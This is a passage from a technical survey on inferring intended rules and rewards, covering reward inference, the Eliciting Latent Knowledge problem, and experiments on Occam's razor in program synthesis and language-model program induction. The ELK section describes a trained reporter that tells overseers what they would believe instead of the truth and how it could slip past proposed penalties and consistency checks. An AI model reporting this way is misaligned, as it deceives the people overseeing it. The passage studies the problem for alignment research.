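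An assumption can also concern how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. The two rewards are opposites and lead to the same action, but her reasoning differs. Examining the steps of that reasoning would show which reward she has only if a variable labeled "probability of winning" really represented that probability, and nobody has labeled the variables in a human brain.

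Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a few assumptions let them infer what a person wants. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone can't identify the reward, because a person who always maximizes a reward looks the same as one who always minimizes its negative. So they added either the assumption that the person is close to optimal or a set of tasks with known rewards. In tests with simulated people moving around a grid, learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated the planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain from learning.

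A system can learn to infer rewards without modeling the planner if it has enough tasks with known rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to map behavior directly to reward. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached toward the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. Training on the rewards inferred from these gestures brought the object 82 percent of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90 percent for training on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. The system needed 1,280 tasks whose rewards were already known from the simulator, and nobody has comparable data for people's deeper preferences. Its guarantee also holds only if new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training behavior.

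*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a person who starts out making mistakes and improves with practice. It proves that some methods can then recover the reward in certain settings and that guarantees are impossible in others.

Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to a wrong reward function. They also cite a result by Joey Hong and colleagues that tiny errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward when actions vary continuously.

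### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

A similar ambiguity arises when the target is what a machine knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show under any plan of action, and the system carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. A plan that lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera looks as good as one that stops the thief. But the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to forecast the video correctly.

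The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different reporters would fit all those cases. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The answer matters most when tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and in those cases the two reporters disagree.

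Unlike Nora's preferences, the diamond's location is a fact, and one correctly labeled case of hidden tampering would rule out the human simulator. But people can't correctly label tampering they don't detect. If they mislabel some training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their errors.

A complexity penalty could select the translator for a weaker predictor and the simulator for a more powerful one. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which may be shorter than the complete model of how people draw conclusions that the simulator needs. But according to Christiano and colleagues, the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's length depends only on the human model. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, for example, the dictionary must specify which arrangements of them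 count as a person in the room.

Christiano and colleagues find penalizing computation time more promising. The translator can look up results the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for each question. But if the training questions need only easy reasoning, the simulator's computation time stays fixed, while the translator's grows as the predictor it has to search gets larger. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether harder training questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

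They also propose penalties aimed more directly at the difference between the two reporters:

- A penalty for using results that the predictor computes late would count against the simulator, which needs the finished video. But suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. What people will believe is then settled before the theft is, so a reporter that answers as soon as either is settled can be both faster and wrong.
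- The translator depends on the details of one predictor, while the simulator needs only its video, so a penalty could apply to reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator can avoid it by giving nonsense answers unless it recognizes the predictor it was trained with. This check is cheap if the predictor is short to describe, as a simulation of physics might be.
- Comparing answers across similar cases might expose a reporter that mentions tampering only when it is visible. A more elaborate simulator could produce answers that pass every consistency check people can apply, though Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

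The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, also describes the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict in its *ELK prize results*. A simulator could get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find believable.

These counterexamples are all thought experiments, so they don't show how often real networks become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so one conceivable failure was enough to reject a proposal. In 2021, Christiano estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that such a method exists.

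In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved theorems that formalize part of the argument. If the people or systems grading the answers make mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible score in all conditions gives the answers the graders would believe. If the graders are perfect during training but would err elsewhere, training may still produce such a model. This second theorem covers only training methods that do not favor some equally capable models over others. A simplicity penalty favors simpler models, so the theorem does not rule one out. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the mismatch of concepts that makes the translator's dictionary long.

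*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to avoid the human simulator by telling a language model during training how good its evaluator is. The model learns to answer for evaluators of varying quality, and when used, it is told to answer for an ideal one. No ideal evaluator graded the training answers, so the method depends on the model extending the pattern as intended.

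## Experiments: does the smallest consistent program generalize best?

Pedro Domingos pointed out in 1999 that people use Occam's razor to mean two things. The first is that if two programs make the same number of errors on new inputs, the simpler one is better because simplicity is valuable in itself. Hardly anyone disputes this. The second is that if two programs fit the training examples equally well, the simpler one will probably make fewer errors on new inputs. In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) use this distinction, call the second claim "generally incorrect", and test it on more than 1,000 learning tasks.

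### Seven ways to choose a logic program

Cropper and Dumančić's experiment uses inductive logic programming, in which a system learns logical rules from positive examples, negative examples and background facts. They illustrate the method with four people. Alice builds Lego models for a living, enjoys Lego and is happy. Bob has the same job but doesn't enjoy Lego, and he is unhappy. Claire and Dave are estate agents, and both are unhappy, although Claire enjoys Lego. The rule "a Lego builder who enjoys Lego is happy" fits all four. Its size is three literals, or basic statements: "A is happy", "A is a Lego builder" and "A enjoys Lego".

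A program can err by missing a positive example or by covering a negative one. A cost function combines these errors, and sometimes the program's size, into a score used to rank programs. Hocquette and Cropper compared seven cost functions.

| Cost function | What it minimizes | Domains where it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Misses plus false alarms | 7 |
| Errors, then size | The same, with ties going to the program with fewer literals | 15 |
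| Description length | Misses plus false alarms plus literals | 10 |
| Misses first | Misses, with ties going to the program with fewer false alarms | 3 |
| Misses first, then size | The same, with remaining ties going to the smaller program | 5 |
| False alarms first | False alarms, with ties going to the program with fewer misses | 4 |
| False alarms first, then size | The same, with remaining ties going to the smaller program | 8 |

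The last column adds up to more than 25, the number of domains, because several cost functions often shared first place.

Ranking programs by "errors, then size" picks the smallest program that fits all the examples, if one exists. This is still common, and the learners in *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) and *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) both do it.

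Earlier comparisons could not isolate the effect of a cost function, because the learners used it only as a guide while they built a program piece by piece. The older system Aleph, for example, picks one rule at a time, so the finished set of rules may not have the lowest possible cost. If such a learner prefers small programs and does badly, the cause may be the preference itself or a search that missed a better small program.

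Hocquette and Cropper removed this ambiguity by using Popper, a system that always finds a program with the lowest cost in its search space. Popper generates a candidate, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to discard other candidates. If a program covers no positive examples, for instance, no stricter version of it can cover any. Popper also uses a constraint solver to find the best way to combine promising small programs into larger ones. Hocquette and Cropper set no time limit, so every search ran until no candidates were left.

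The experiments used the same language for all seven cost functions in each task, which makes the comparison fair, but they did not test how the results change with the language.

### What minimizing size changed

The 25 domains included chess endgames, image puzzles, toxicology and text transformations. Minimizing errors averaged 88 percent accuracy on new examples, compared with 87 percent for "errors, then size" and 83 percent for description length. All three did significantly better than the four cost functions that put one kind of error first.

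So on average the preference for small programs made almost no difference. Across domains, the accuracies with and without it had a correlation of 1.00. This is partly because the design uses size only to break ties between programs with equally few errors, and a learner that ignores size may still return a small program by chance. In many domains, the extra conditions in the longer programs were redundant and didn't affect the answers.

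The averages combine gains and losses. Breaking ties by size lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on tasks about Alzheimer's drugs, but raised it by 2 points on the text transformations and by 1 point on Zendo, a game in which players try to discover a secret rule. When the learner minimized misses first, the size preference lowered accuracy by 8 points on a collection of facts about sports and raised it by 3 points on the text transformations. In the table's rankings, "errors, then size" beat "errors" in at least eight domains, so its slightly lower average must come from a few larger losses.

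Preferring smaller programs made a statistically significant difference on the artificial tasks but not on the real ones. Hocquette and Cropper's explanation is that people often build artificial tasks around a simple rule, while real data tend to be noisy and have more complicated relationships. They conclude that the preference helps when it suits the domain and has no inherent advantage.

The text transformations only partly fit this division. They come from real users who posted examples in online forums, yet preferring small programs improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points, depending on how the learner ranked errors. Hocquette and Cropper attribute the gain to recursion, because a short program that calls itself can handle text of any length. Another likely reason is that each user had a rule in mind, and people tend to think of fairly short rules. Nothing similar limits the complexity of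 what makes a chemical carcinogenic. If this is right, programming by example is a favorable case for preferring small programs, even with real data.

With fewer than ten positive examples, breaking ties by size improved accuracy for both "errors" and "misses first". Description length did significantly worse than every other cost function. The Lego example shows why. The empty program, which classifies nobody as happy, has no literals and misses only Alice, so its cost is 1. The correct rule makes no errors but has three literals, so its cost is 3. Description length therefore selects the empty program. It would select the correct rule only if there were at least four people like Alice.

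The same thing happened in data about a university computer science department. The program with the fewest errors had five literals and covered five positive examples and two negative ones. It made three fewer errors than the empty program but had five more literals, so minimizing description length ruled it out. With more than 100 positive examples, a rule can easily prevent more errors than it has literals, and description length did better than all the other cost functions.

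On the noisy data, the three cost functions that add up both kinds of error again did best. Minimizing false alarms first sometimes led to the empty program, because a useful rule with even one false alarm then ranks below a program that covers nothing.

### What accuracy reveals about the intended rule

Test accuracy measures agreement with a set of correct answers, so whether it reflects anyone's intention depends on where those answers came from. In Zendo, a player invents the secret rule, and every test error is a departure from that rule. In toxicology, the answers come from experiments on rodents, so nobody intended a rule for the learner to find. About half of the 25 domains use real-world data, and in many of these nobody had a rule in mind, so the overall averages don't measure how often a learner finds the rule a person intended.

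High accuracy can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In the domain where systems learn game rules from records of play, tasks average 2,745 positive and 375,995 negative training examples. A program that always answers "no" would be right on 99.3 percent of these examples without learning anything about the game. Hocquette and Cropper therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on positive and negative examples. By that measure, description length came last of the seven.

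Even when a person did have a rule in mind, an average accuracy of 87 percent does not show how often the learner found exactly that rule. It might have found the rule in 87 percent of tasks and failed completely in the rest, or it might have been slightly wrong every time. A perfect score is better evidence, but only about inputs like those in the test. The rules "second word" and "last word" would both score 100 percent on a test made up of two-word names. The online notebook entry *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* objects to proofs of Occam's razor on the related ground that the razor "is about truth, not about generalization performance".

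### Paying for examples as well as rules

Hocquette and Cropper's version of description length counts one literal as equal to one error, and they acknowledge that other versions are possible. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, use a more precise measure. The learner imagines sending the training examples to someone who already knows the background facts. The message first states a program and then states the examples with the program's help. The best program is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

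total length = −log₂ P(program) − log₂ P(examples given the program).

The prior P(program) depends on more than the program's size. It also favors general predicates. A predicate is a property or relation that a rule can mention, such as "even", and it counts as general if it appears in a large share of the background facts. In Sharma and colleagues' worked example, the facts say which of the numbers from 0 to 9 are prime, even or odd. They count 16 facts, of which 4 are about primes and 6 are about even numbers. Mentioning "prime" therefore costs −log₂(4/16) = 2 bits, while "even" costs only 1.4. (The facts they list actually number 14, which would bring "prime" down to 1.8 bits.)

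Suppose the learner must infer what f means from examples in which f is true of 2 and 5 but not of 3. One candidate is "f is true of prime numbers", which is wrong about 3. Five parts of its message add to the message's length.

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| Mentioning the predicate "prime" | 2.0 |
| Stating how reliable the rule is | 6.5 |
| Stating how many of the examples it covers | 3.6 |
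| Picking out the three examples from the four primes | 2.0 |
| Stating which examples are positive and which are negative | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

Counting the bits needed to pick out the examples discourages rules that cover too much. There are four ways to choose three numbers from the four primes, so identifying the right choice takes 2 bits. A rule that covered all ten numbers would leave 120 possible choices, and identifying the right one would take 6.9 bits. The prior's preference for general predicates resembles Bennett's preference for weak hypotheses, but counting these bits favors narrower rules.

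The simpler sum of errors and literals has no such penalty. If all the training examples are positive, it favors a program that accepts every input, because that program is tiny and makes no training errors.

To compare the two measures, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs for each task and took the best program according to each measure. On 30 standard tasks, they found no significant difference in balanced accuracy, and adding noise didn't change that. The advantage of message length appeared when examples were few or mostly of one kind:

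- With a single training example, message length was 6.8 points more accurate. It also had a significant advantage at the seven larger sizes they tested, up to 500 examples.
- With 20 or 50 examples in varying proportions of positive and negative, it did better in all 12 conditions, and in 11 of them the difference was significant.
- In a separate test with a more systematic search, it was 9.2 points more accurate when all examples were positive and 25.9 points more accurate when all were negative.

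Preferring general predicates gave a gain of 6.6 points over a prior that treated all predicates alike when there was one example, but made no significant difference with more examples. This is consistent with the theory, which would suggest that the choice of prior matters most when there is almost no data.

A spreadsheet user also supplies few examples, all of them positive, so these results are encouraging for programming by example. But the tasks didn't include text transformations, and the method was limited to programs without recursion. Neither search was guaranteed to find the best program, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the measure from that of the search as cleanly as Hocquette and Cropper's do.

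### When the right program is not the smallest

Murphy and Pazzani, in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, avoided the problem of imperfect search by constructing every consistent program. Their programs were decision trees, which classify a case by testing its features one at a time. Their main target was the rule "X, Y and Z are all true, or A and B are both true". Five yes-or-no features allow only 32 possible cases. In each of 100 trials, they built every tree that fit 20 of these cases and tested the trees on the other 12.

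The smallest correct tree for this rule has eight questions. Smaller trees often fitted the 20 training cases, but any that did had to give the wrong answer for at least one other case. The smallest of these trees were not the most accurate. Trees with five questions did better on average than trees with four, and trees with seven did better than trees with six.

The smallest trees still generalized poorly with more training data. When Murphy and Pazzani trained on 31 of the 32 cases, every consistent tree with fewer than eight questions necessarily got the last case wrong, because the smallest tree that classifies all 32 cases correctly has eight questions.

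Even so, preferring the smallest tree was a reasonable policy. In 1,000 further trials on the same rule, it worked better on average than preferring a tree larger by any fixed number of questions. A policy tailored to the rule could do better. When the smallest consistent tree had six questions, a randomly chosen tree with eight was more accurate 56 percent of the time and less accurate 23 percent of the time. But a learner would need to know something about the rule to choose that policy. For very simple rules, such as "A is true", the smallest trees were the most accurate. Murphy and Pazzani conclude that the best policy depends on which rules a learner is likely to encounter, and recommend preferring simple trees when the learner doesn't know this.

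Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, argue that earlier studies covered too few problems to settle the matter. They sampled consistent trees for many real-world domains and report convincing evidence that smaller trees are more accurate. This can be true even if the smallest tree is not the most accurate. In Murphy and Pazzani's own data, the smaller of two randomly chosen consistent trees was more likely to be the more accurate.

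The strongest result in favor of small programs comes from programs with loops. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) describes a system that writes code close to a processor's own instructions, for tasks such as merging two lists or finding a square root. The system repeatedly makes small random changes to a program and keeps the ones that lead to substantial improvement. Once a program passes all the training examples (usually 200), the system tries to shorten it. Many tests used much longer lists than the training examples, with up to 2,001 numbers instead of 21.

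In Rosin's experiments, 79.9 percent of the programs that passed training also passed every test, averaged over the 18 tasks the system solved. The figure was 84.3 percent for the final, shortened program from each run, and 100 percent for runs that reached the smallest size found for the task.

This measure of success is closer to what a user needs than average accuracy, because one wrong output counts as failure. But "smallest" means the smallest program that any run found, and a smaller one could exist and be wrong. On three of the 18 tasks, only one run succeeded completely. The 100 percent figure also depends on a change to the sorting task. No program finished sorting the largest lists within the original time limit, so Rosin relaxed the limit for the test, and the smallest program then passed.

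The results probably differ from those for decision trees because these examples were harder to fit with a small program. A tree with six questions could fit 20 cases without capturing the rule behind them. A program that handled 200 examples one at a time would need far more than the 4 to 14 working instructions in Rosin's smallest programs. A program that short has to rely on something the examples have in common, and a loop lets it apply that to lists of any length.

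### Larger languages, more unintended rules

Restricting the language, like preferring small programs, limits the choice among consistent programs. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens as the language grows. The synthesizer receives a specification of what the program must do and starts with no examples. In each round, it proposes a program that fits the examples collected so far. A checker then either proves that the program meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which becomes a new example.

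Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the language that fit the examples but violate the specification. If the specification captures what the person wants, these programs are rules the person did not intend. Adding programs to the language never reduces this number.

A counting argument shows that overfitting is unavoidable in a rich enough language. A set of m examples can single out at most one function, so if a language has more functions than there are possible sets of m examples, at least one function can't be singled out by any m examples. For instance, with three possible inputs and yes-or-no outputs, there are only six possible single examples, so in any language with seven functions, at least one can't be identified from a single example.

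A related theorem shows that for any number of examples m, any synthesizer and a rich enough language, there is a solvable problem on which the synthesizer needs more than m examples, even if the checker chooses the most helpful counterexamples. A different synthesizer could solve that problem immediately by proposing the right program first. Like the bounds for short programs, the theorem therefore doesn't determine which programs a synthesizer should try first.

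Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesizers on 180 problems with six languages of increasing richness. Each problem asked for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true every time a loop repeats and helps prove the loop correct. The smallest language could only compare numbers for equality, and the largest allowed arbitrary integer arithmetic. Richer languages made some problems solvable, but every synthesizer also failed on problems it had solved with a smaller language. For example, the synthesizer CVC4 failed on 21 of these problems when the language gained multiplication by constants.

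Part of the difficulty is that a larger language takes longer to search. Padhi and colleagues separated this effect from overfitting by counting rounds in one synthesizer, LoopInvGen, which needs another round each time it produces an unintended rule. When a larger language slowed it down, the number of rounds rose in 27 percent of cases and stayed the same in 67 percent. Overfitting therefore contributed to the slowdown but was not the main cause.

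On one problem, LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds and a third of a second with a language that could only compare numbers. It needed 57 rounds when the language included addition and subtraction, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest language. It generated conditions such as y(m − 1) = m, which happened to fit the examples but were irrelevant to the final answer.

Their first remedy is to run several copies of a synthesizer at once, each with a different language, and accept the first solution. With this change, richer languages tended to reduce the number of failures. Running many copies takes a lot of computation, so they developed a method that searches all the languages in a single run. It tries programs in increasing order of c^k, where c is the number of building blocks in the language and k is the size of the program. For example, it tries a program of size three from a language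 with ten building blocks (10^3 = 1,000) before a program of size two from a language with forty (40^2 = 1,600).

This ordering ranks programs by a form of description length. If choosing one of c building blocks takes log₂ c bits, a program with k of them takes k log₂ c bits, which is the logarithm of c^k. The longer program in the example takes about 10.0 bits and the shorter one about 10.6, because the shorter one is written in a larger language, where each symbol takes more bits. On the 127 problems in the invariant section of a 2018 synthesis competition, the winning version of LoopInvGen solved 115 in 2,191 seconds, and the version with the new search solved 117 in 429 seconds.

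Padhi and colleagues note that their definition of overfitting does not apply to programming by example, where the examples are the whole specification and every consistent program satisfies it. An unintended rule would make LoopInvGen run one more round, but a spreadsheet user would receive that rule as the answer. Expanding the language gradually can still help such users. Padhi and colleagues cite work by Jeevana Priya Inala and Rishabh Singh on combining web data with spreadsheets, in which searching small languages before larger ones greatly reduced the number of examples needed to find a program that generalized well.

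## Experiments: learned priors and questions to the user

The designer of a domain-specific language decides which programs are short, and so has to guess what users will want. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can replace much of this guesswork. Its training data include a lot of code that people wrote, so its predictions reflect the programs people tend to write.

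### A prior learned from human code

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a program, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole program, and the −log₂ of that product is a description length. By this measure, a familiar program is short even if it has a lot of text.

In Python, `name[4:]` returns everything from the fifth character on, and `name.split()[-1]` returns the last word. The second expression has twice as many characters, so a simplicity prior based on character count favors the first. But programmers often split text into words and rarely cut names at a fixed position, so a language model would probably favor the second.

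Li and Ellis (2024) give a more striking case in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, where the task is to expand the abbreviations of American states from examples such as "NY" to "New York" and "CA" to "California". Their model wrote out a table of states, using general knowledge that the examples don't contain. A table of only the states in the examples would fit the examples equally well and be much shorter, but it would fail on any other state.

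The error bound for short programs also holds for a learned prior. Chan and Cotterell prove a version that replaces L ln 2 with ln(1/p), where p is the program's prior probability. This version also assumes that the prior is fixed in advance.

A learned prior also makes the search much faster. With an alphabet of 10 symbols, there are 10^20 possible programs of 20 symbols, too many to try in order of length. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) instead give a language model some of the labeled examples and ask it for candidate programs. They run each candidate on held-out examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. With 200 labeled examples, this method often recovered the exact rule in tasks such as recognizing prime numbers. In the search they show for primes, the model began with rules of thumb about digits, moved on to remainders, and ended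 with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm that is fast for large numbers. A program that checks every possible divisor is shorter, so a search in order of length would have reached it first.

The held-back examples serve the same purpose as the fresh ones in SynGuar, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the program. If a model proposes 100 programs without access to 100 held-back examples, any program that gets all of those examples right has an error of at most 7.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The prior affects only whether a good program is among the 100 proposed.

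In 2024, language models without special training were still poor at programming by example, so Li and Ellis fine-tuned one for the task. They started with a few dozen problems, used a language model to generate many similar programs and inputs, and ran the programs to get the outputs. Then they trained their model to recover each program from its inputs and outputs. The resulting system passed every held-out test on 82 percent of text-editing tasks, compared with 33 percent for FlashFill.

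The model proposed at least one correct program in 88 percent of the tasks. The system chose at random among the proposals that fitted the examples, so in about 6 percent of tasks it returned an unintended rule even though the model had proposed the intended one. More failures came from the 12 percent of tasks in which the model never proposed a correct program.

Li and Ellis also examined which problems needed the most computation. Program length predicted this poorly, and the program's description length under the trained model, given the examples, predicted it better. But the learned prior depended on its training tasks. A smaller version of the model solved 76 percent of a set of difficult text tasks after training on similar ones, and 59 percent after training on easier ones.

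A year later, general-purpose models could do such tasks without extra training. In *PBE Meets LLM* (Zhang and Park, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote programs that rearrange tables. It scored 79.7 percent on a measure that gives partial credit for partly correct rows, compared with 57.1 and 47.3 percent for two systems that search a restricted language. The language models still often produced wrong programs when the examples were ambiguous.

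### Ten examples and a hidden function

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that lets researchers estimate how often a language model's program fits the examples but is still wrong. It contains 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, taken from sets of programming exercises. For each function, the model gets ten inputs with their outputs but no description. It can choose further inputs and get their outputs, up to a total of 30 examples. It can also submit a program, up to two times, to a differential-testing oracle, a tool that searches for an input on which the program and the hidden function disagree. If the oracle finds one, the model receives it as a counterexample.

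The best of the 18 models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a program that passed the oracle in 52.7 percent of problems. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, did so in 4.8 percent. Much stronger models have appeared since. All 18 models did better when they also got the function's name, such as "is_palindrome", and o3-mini's success rate rose to 59.5 percent. A name is direct evidence of what the programmer intended, and it can rule out many programs that fit all ten examples.

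Wei and colleagues tested whether ten examples are enough by checking the first program o3-mini submitted for each problem, with and without function names. This program fitted all ten initial examples in 67.6 percent of cases but passed the oracle in only 38.9 percent. So 42 percent of the programs that fitted the examples differed from the hidden function on some input.

That figure probably overstates how often a user would be unhappy. In one case, the model wrote a program that compared the items in a list in pairs to check whether they were all different. The oracle rejected it because the hidden function crashes on an unusual kind of list and the model's program does not. Few users would care about such a list, so this hardly counts as an unintended rule. The oracle can also accept a program that differs from the hidden function, because no procedure can decide in general whether two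 programs always agree.

When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 examples to 30, o3-mini's success rate rose only slightly, from 51.3 to 56.1 percent, averaged over the versions with and without names.

### Do language models prefer simple explanations?

Familiarity and simplicity are hard to separate in ordinary code, because much of the code people write is simple. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) separates them by using invented words. In one example, Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. Rompuses and sarpers are kinds of dalpist. Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rainy, and the model has to explain why. All three observations can be explained by the single hypothesis "dalpists are rainy" or by three separate hypotheses, "rompuses are rainy", "sarpers are rainy" and "Jerry is rainy".

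Sun and Saparov generated worlds structured as trees of kinds and subkinds, hid some of the facts, and asked models to supply hypotheses. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts, which are always the simplest explanation. The difference is like that between fitting the examples and finding the intended rule.

They also score the quality of an answer by how much work each hypothesis does:

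quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest explanation).

In a worked example about real animals, the simplest explanation has three hypotheses, including "all rodents are mammals". Each helps explain three observations, so the average is 3. A model's answer splits the claim about rodents into one about rats and one about squirrels, and adds a redundant claim about cats. Its five hypotheses are used ten times in total, an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero.

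With a single hidden fact and a one-level tree, all the models were more than 80 percent accurate by both standards. With several hidden facts, most models' accuracy fell from above 80 percent to below 50 percent when the tree grew from one level to two. The average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, but the number of facts about the world that the models had to track also rose, from 9 to 14. In small worlds, the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and o3, explained all the observations almost every time. They found the simplest explanation less often, and their success rate at this fell faster as the worlds grew.

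Some wrong answers were unnecessarily complicated. For instance, an answer would include both the rule that every gomper is rainy and the rule that every dropant is rainy, although the world's description already listed dropants as gompers. Others repeated an observation as its own explanation. These answers fit the data the way a program that memorizes a list of examples does.

Sun and Saparov checked their quality score against the judgments of three people, who chose the best of three explanations for each of 100 questions. The score agreed with the majority 79 percent of the time, while a rule based on length agreed only 51 percent of the time. The instructions were to choose the most concise explanation that accounted for the observations, so even people looking for brevity did not always pick the shortest text.

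Because the correct answer is the simplest one by design, the test measures how well models follow Occam's razor, but not whether Occam's razor leads to the rule a person has in mind. It also suggests that designers of a synthesizer can't rely on a language model to supply a preference for simplicity. If they want one, they may have to add it when they rank the model's proposals.

### What the choice of examples reveals

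The methods so far use an example only to test whether a program gives the right output. But people who want to be understood choose their examples with that in mind, so the choice is also informative. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) built this idea into a synthesizer in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*. "Pragmatic" refers to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners infer what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

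They explain the method with a row of four cells. The user has in mind a block of one or more adjacent filled cells, so there are ten possible blocks. The user gives examples by revealing whether particular cells are filled or empty. If the user reveals that cell 2 is filled and then that cell 3 is, four blocks fit the examples. Most people would guess that the block is just cells 2 and 3, because someone with a longer block in mind would probably have revealed one of its ends.

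The calculation has three stages:

1. The literal listener is a synthesizer with no preferences. It gives the same weight to every block that fits.
2. The speaker is a model of the user. It picks each example with a probability proportional to the weight the literal listener would then give to the right block.
3. The pragmatic listener is the improved synthesizer. It weights each block by the probability that the speaker, with that block in mind, would have given these examples.

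| Filled cells | Literal listener | Speaker reveals cell 2 first | Speaker then reveals cell 3 | Both | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 25% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 7.5% | 31% |
| 1–3 | 25% | 22.2% | 30.0% | 6.7% | 28% |
| 2–4 | 25% | 22.2% | 23.1% | 5.1% | 21% |
| 1–4 | 25% | 20.0% | 23.1% | 4.6% | 19% |

The first speaker column shows how this works. If all four cells are filled, revealing cell 1 or cell 4 leaves four possible blocks, and revealing cell 2 or cell 3 leaves six. The literal listener therefore gives the right block a weight of 1/4 after an end cell and 1/6 after a middle cell. These four weights add up to 5/6, so the probability that the speaker starts with cell 2 is (1/6)/(5/6), or 20 percent. If only cells 2 and 3 are filled, each of the speaker's four possible examples leaves six blocks, so the probability is 25 percent.

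The increase from 25 to 31 percent is modest, but it puts the right block first. All ten blocks start with equal weight, so the calculation has no built-in preference for short ones. The shortest block ranks first here because a user who had it in mind could not have revealed anything more informative. In this small case, a preference that looks like Occam's razor follows from an assumption about how people communicate.

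Pu and colleagues tested the method with 48 people recruited online. Each person had to get two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, to reproduce patterns of colored symbols on a seven-by-seven grid. The robots could produce 17,976 different patterns and displayed a new guess after every symbol the person placed. People communicated their patterns more efficiently to the pragmatic robot.

The exact calculation has to consider every program and every example, which is impossible in a realistic language. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) approximates it with two neural networks, one that proposes examples for a program and one that proposes programs for a set of examples. The method fills in a small table like the one above for a sample of these proposals, picks the most informative example, and uses the results to train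 both networks further. Training needs no examples from people, though the researchers used 40 sets of human examples to choose which version of the network to keep.

Eleven people then tried to communicate regular expressions, which are patterns that a string of text either matches or doesn't, using up to ten examples each. A network trained on randomly chosen examples found the right pattern in 43.4 percent of cases. One trained further on human examples for 400 patterns reached 58.7 percent, and the pragmatic one reached 66.1 percent. The pragmatic network was clearly better than the first, but the margin of error is too large to say that it was better than the one trained on human examples.

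In one session, the target was "a 4 followed by at least two A's", and the user gave a 4 followed by a long row of A's. The ordinary network predicted that a single A would be enough. The pragmatic network predicted the target correctly, presumably because a user who wanted to allow a single A would probably have shown "4A".

In both studies, people knew they were communicating with a machine and chose their examples for that purpose. Someone who fills in the top rows of a spreadsheet instead takes the names in the order they come. A pragmatic system would treat that order as meaningful, and might infer that a user who gave no three-word names didn't care about them. However, Pu and colleagues point out that people can learn a system's conventions, and both studies gave users a chance to do so by showing them the system's guess after each example.

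### Choosing the most informative question

A system can also choose the examples itself and ask the user for the outputs. Chan and Cotterell combine such questions with a language model as the prior. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It prompts the language model with the starting examples and collects 64 programs. Programs that get a starting example wrong have no weight.
2. It runs the programs on 64 test inputs, which another language model has generated to resemble the real ones. Programs that give the same outputs on all 64 form an equivalence class, and the weight of the class is the sum of their weights.
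3. It finds the test input whose answer would be most informative and asks the user for the correct output.
4. It removes every program that gives a different output and rescales the remaining weights.
5. It stops when one class has more than half of the weight, and returns a program from that class. Otherwise it asks another question.

If too few programs survive, the algorithm prompts the model again with the answers included. The new prompt changes which programs the model tends to write, so the algorithm reweights the new programs to restore the original prior.

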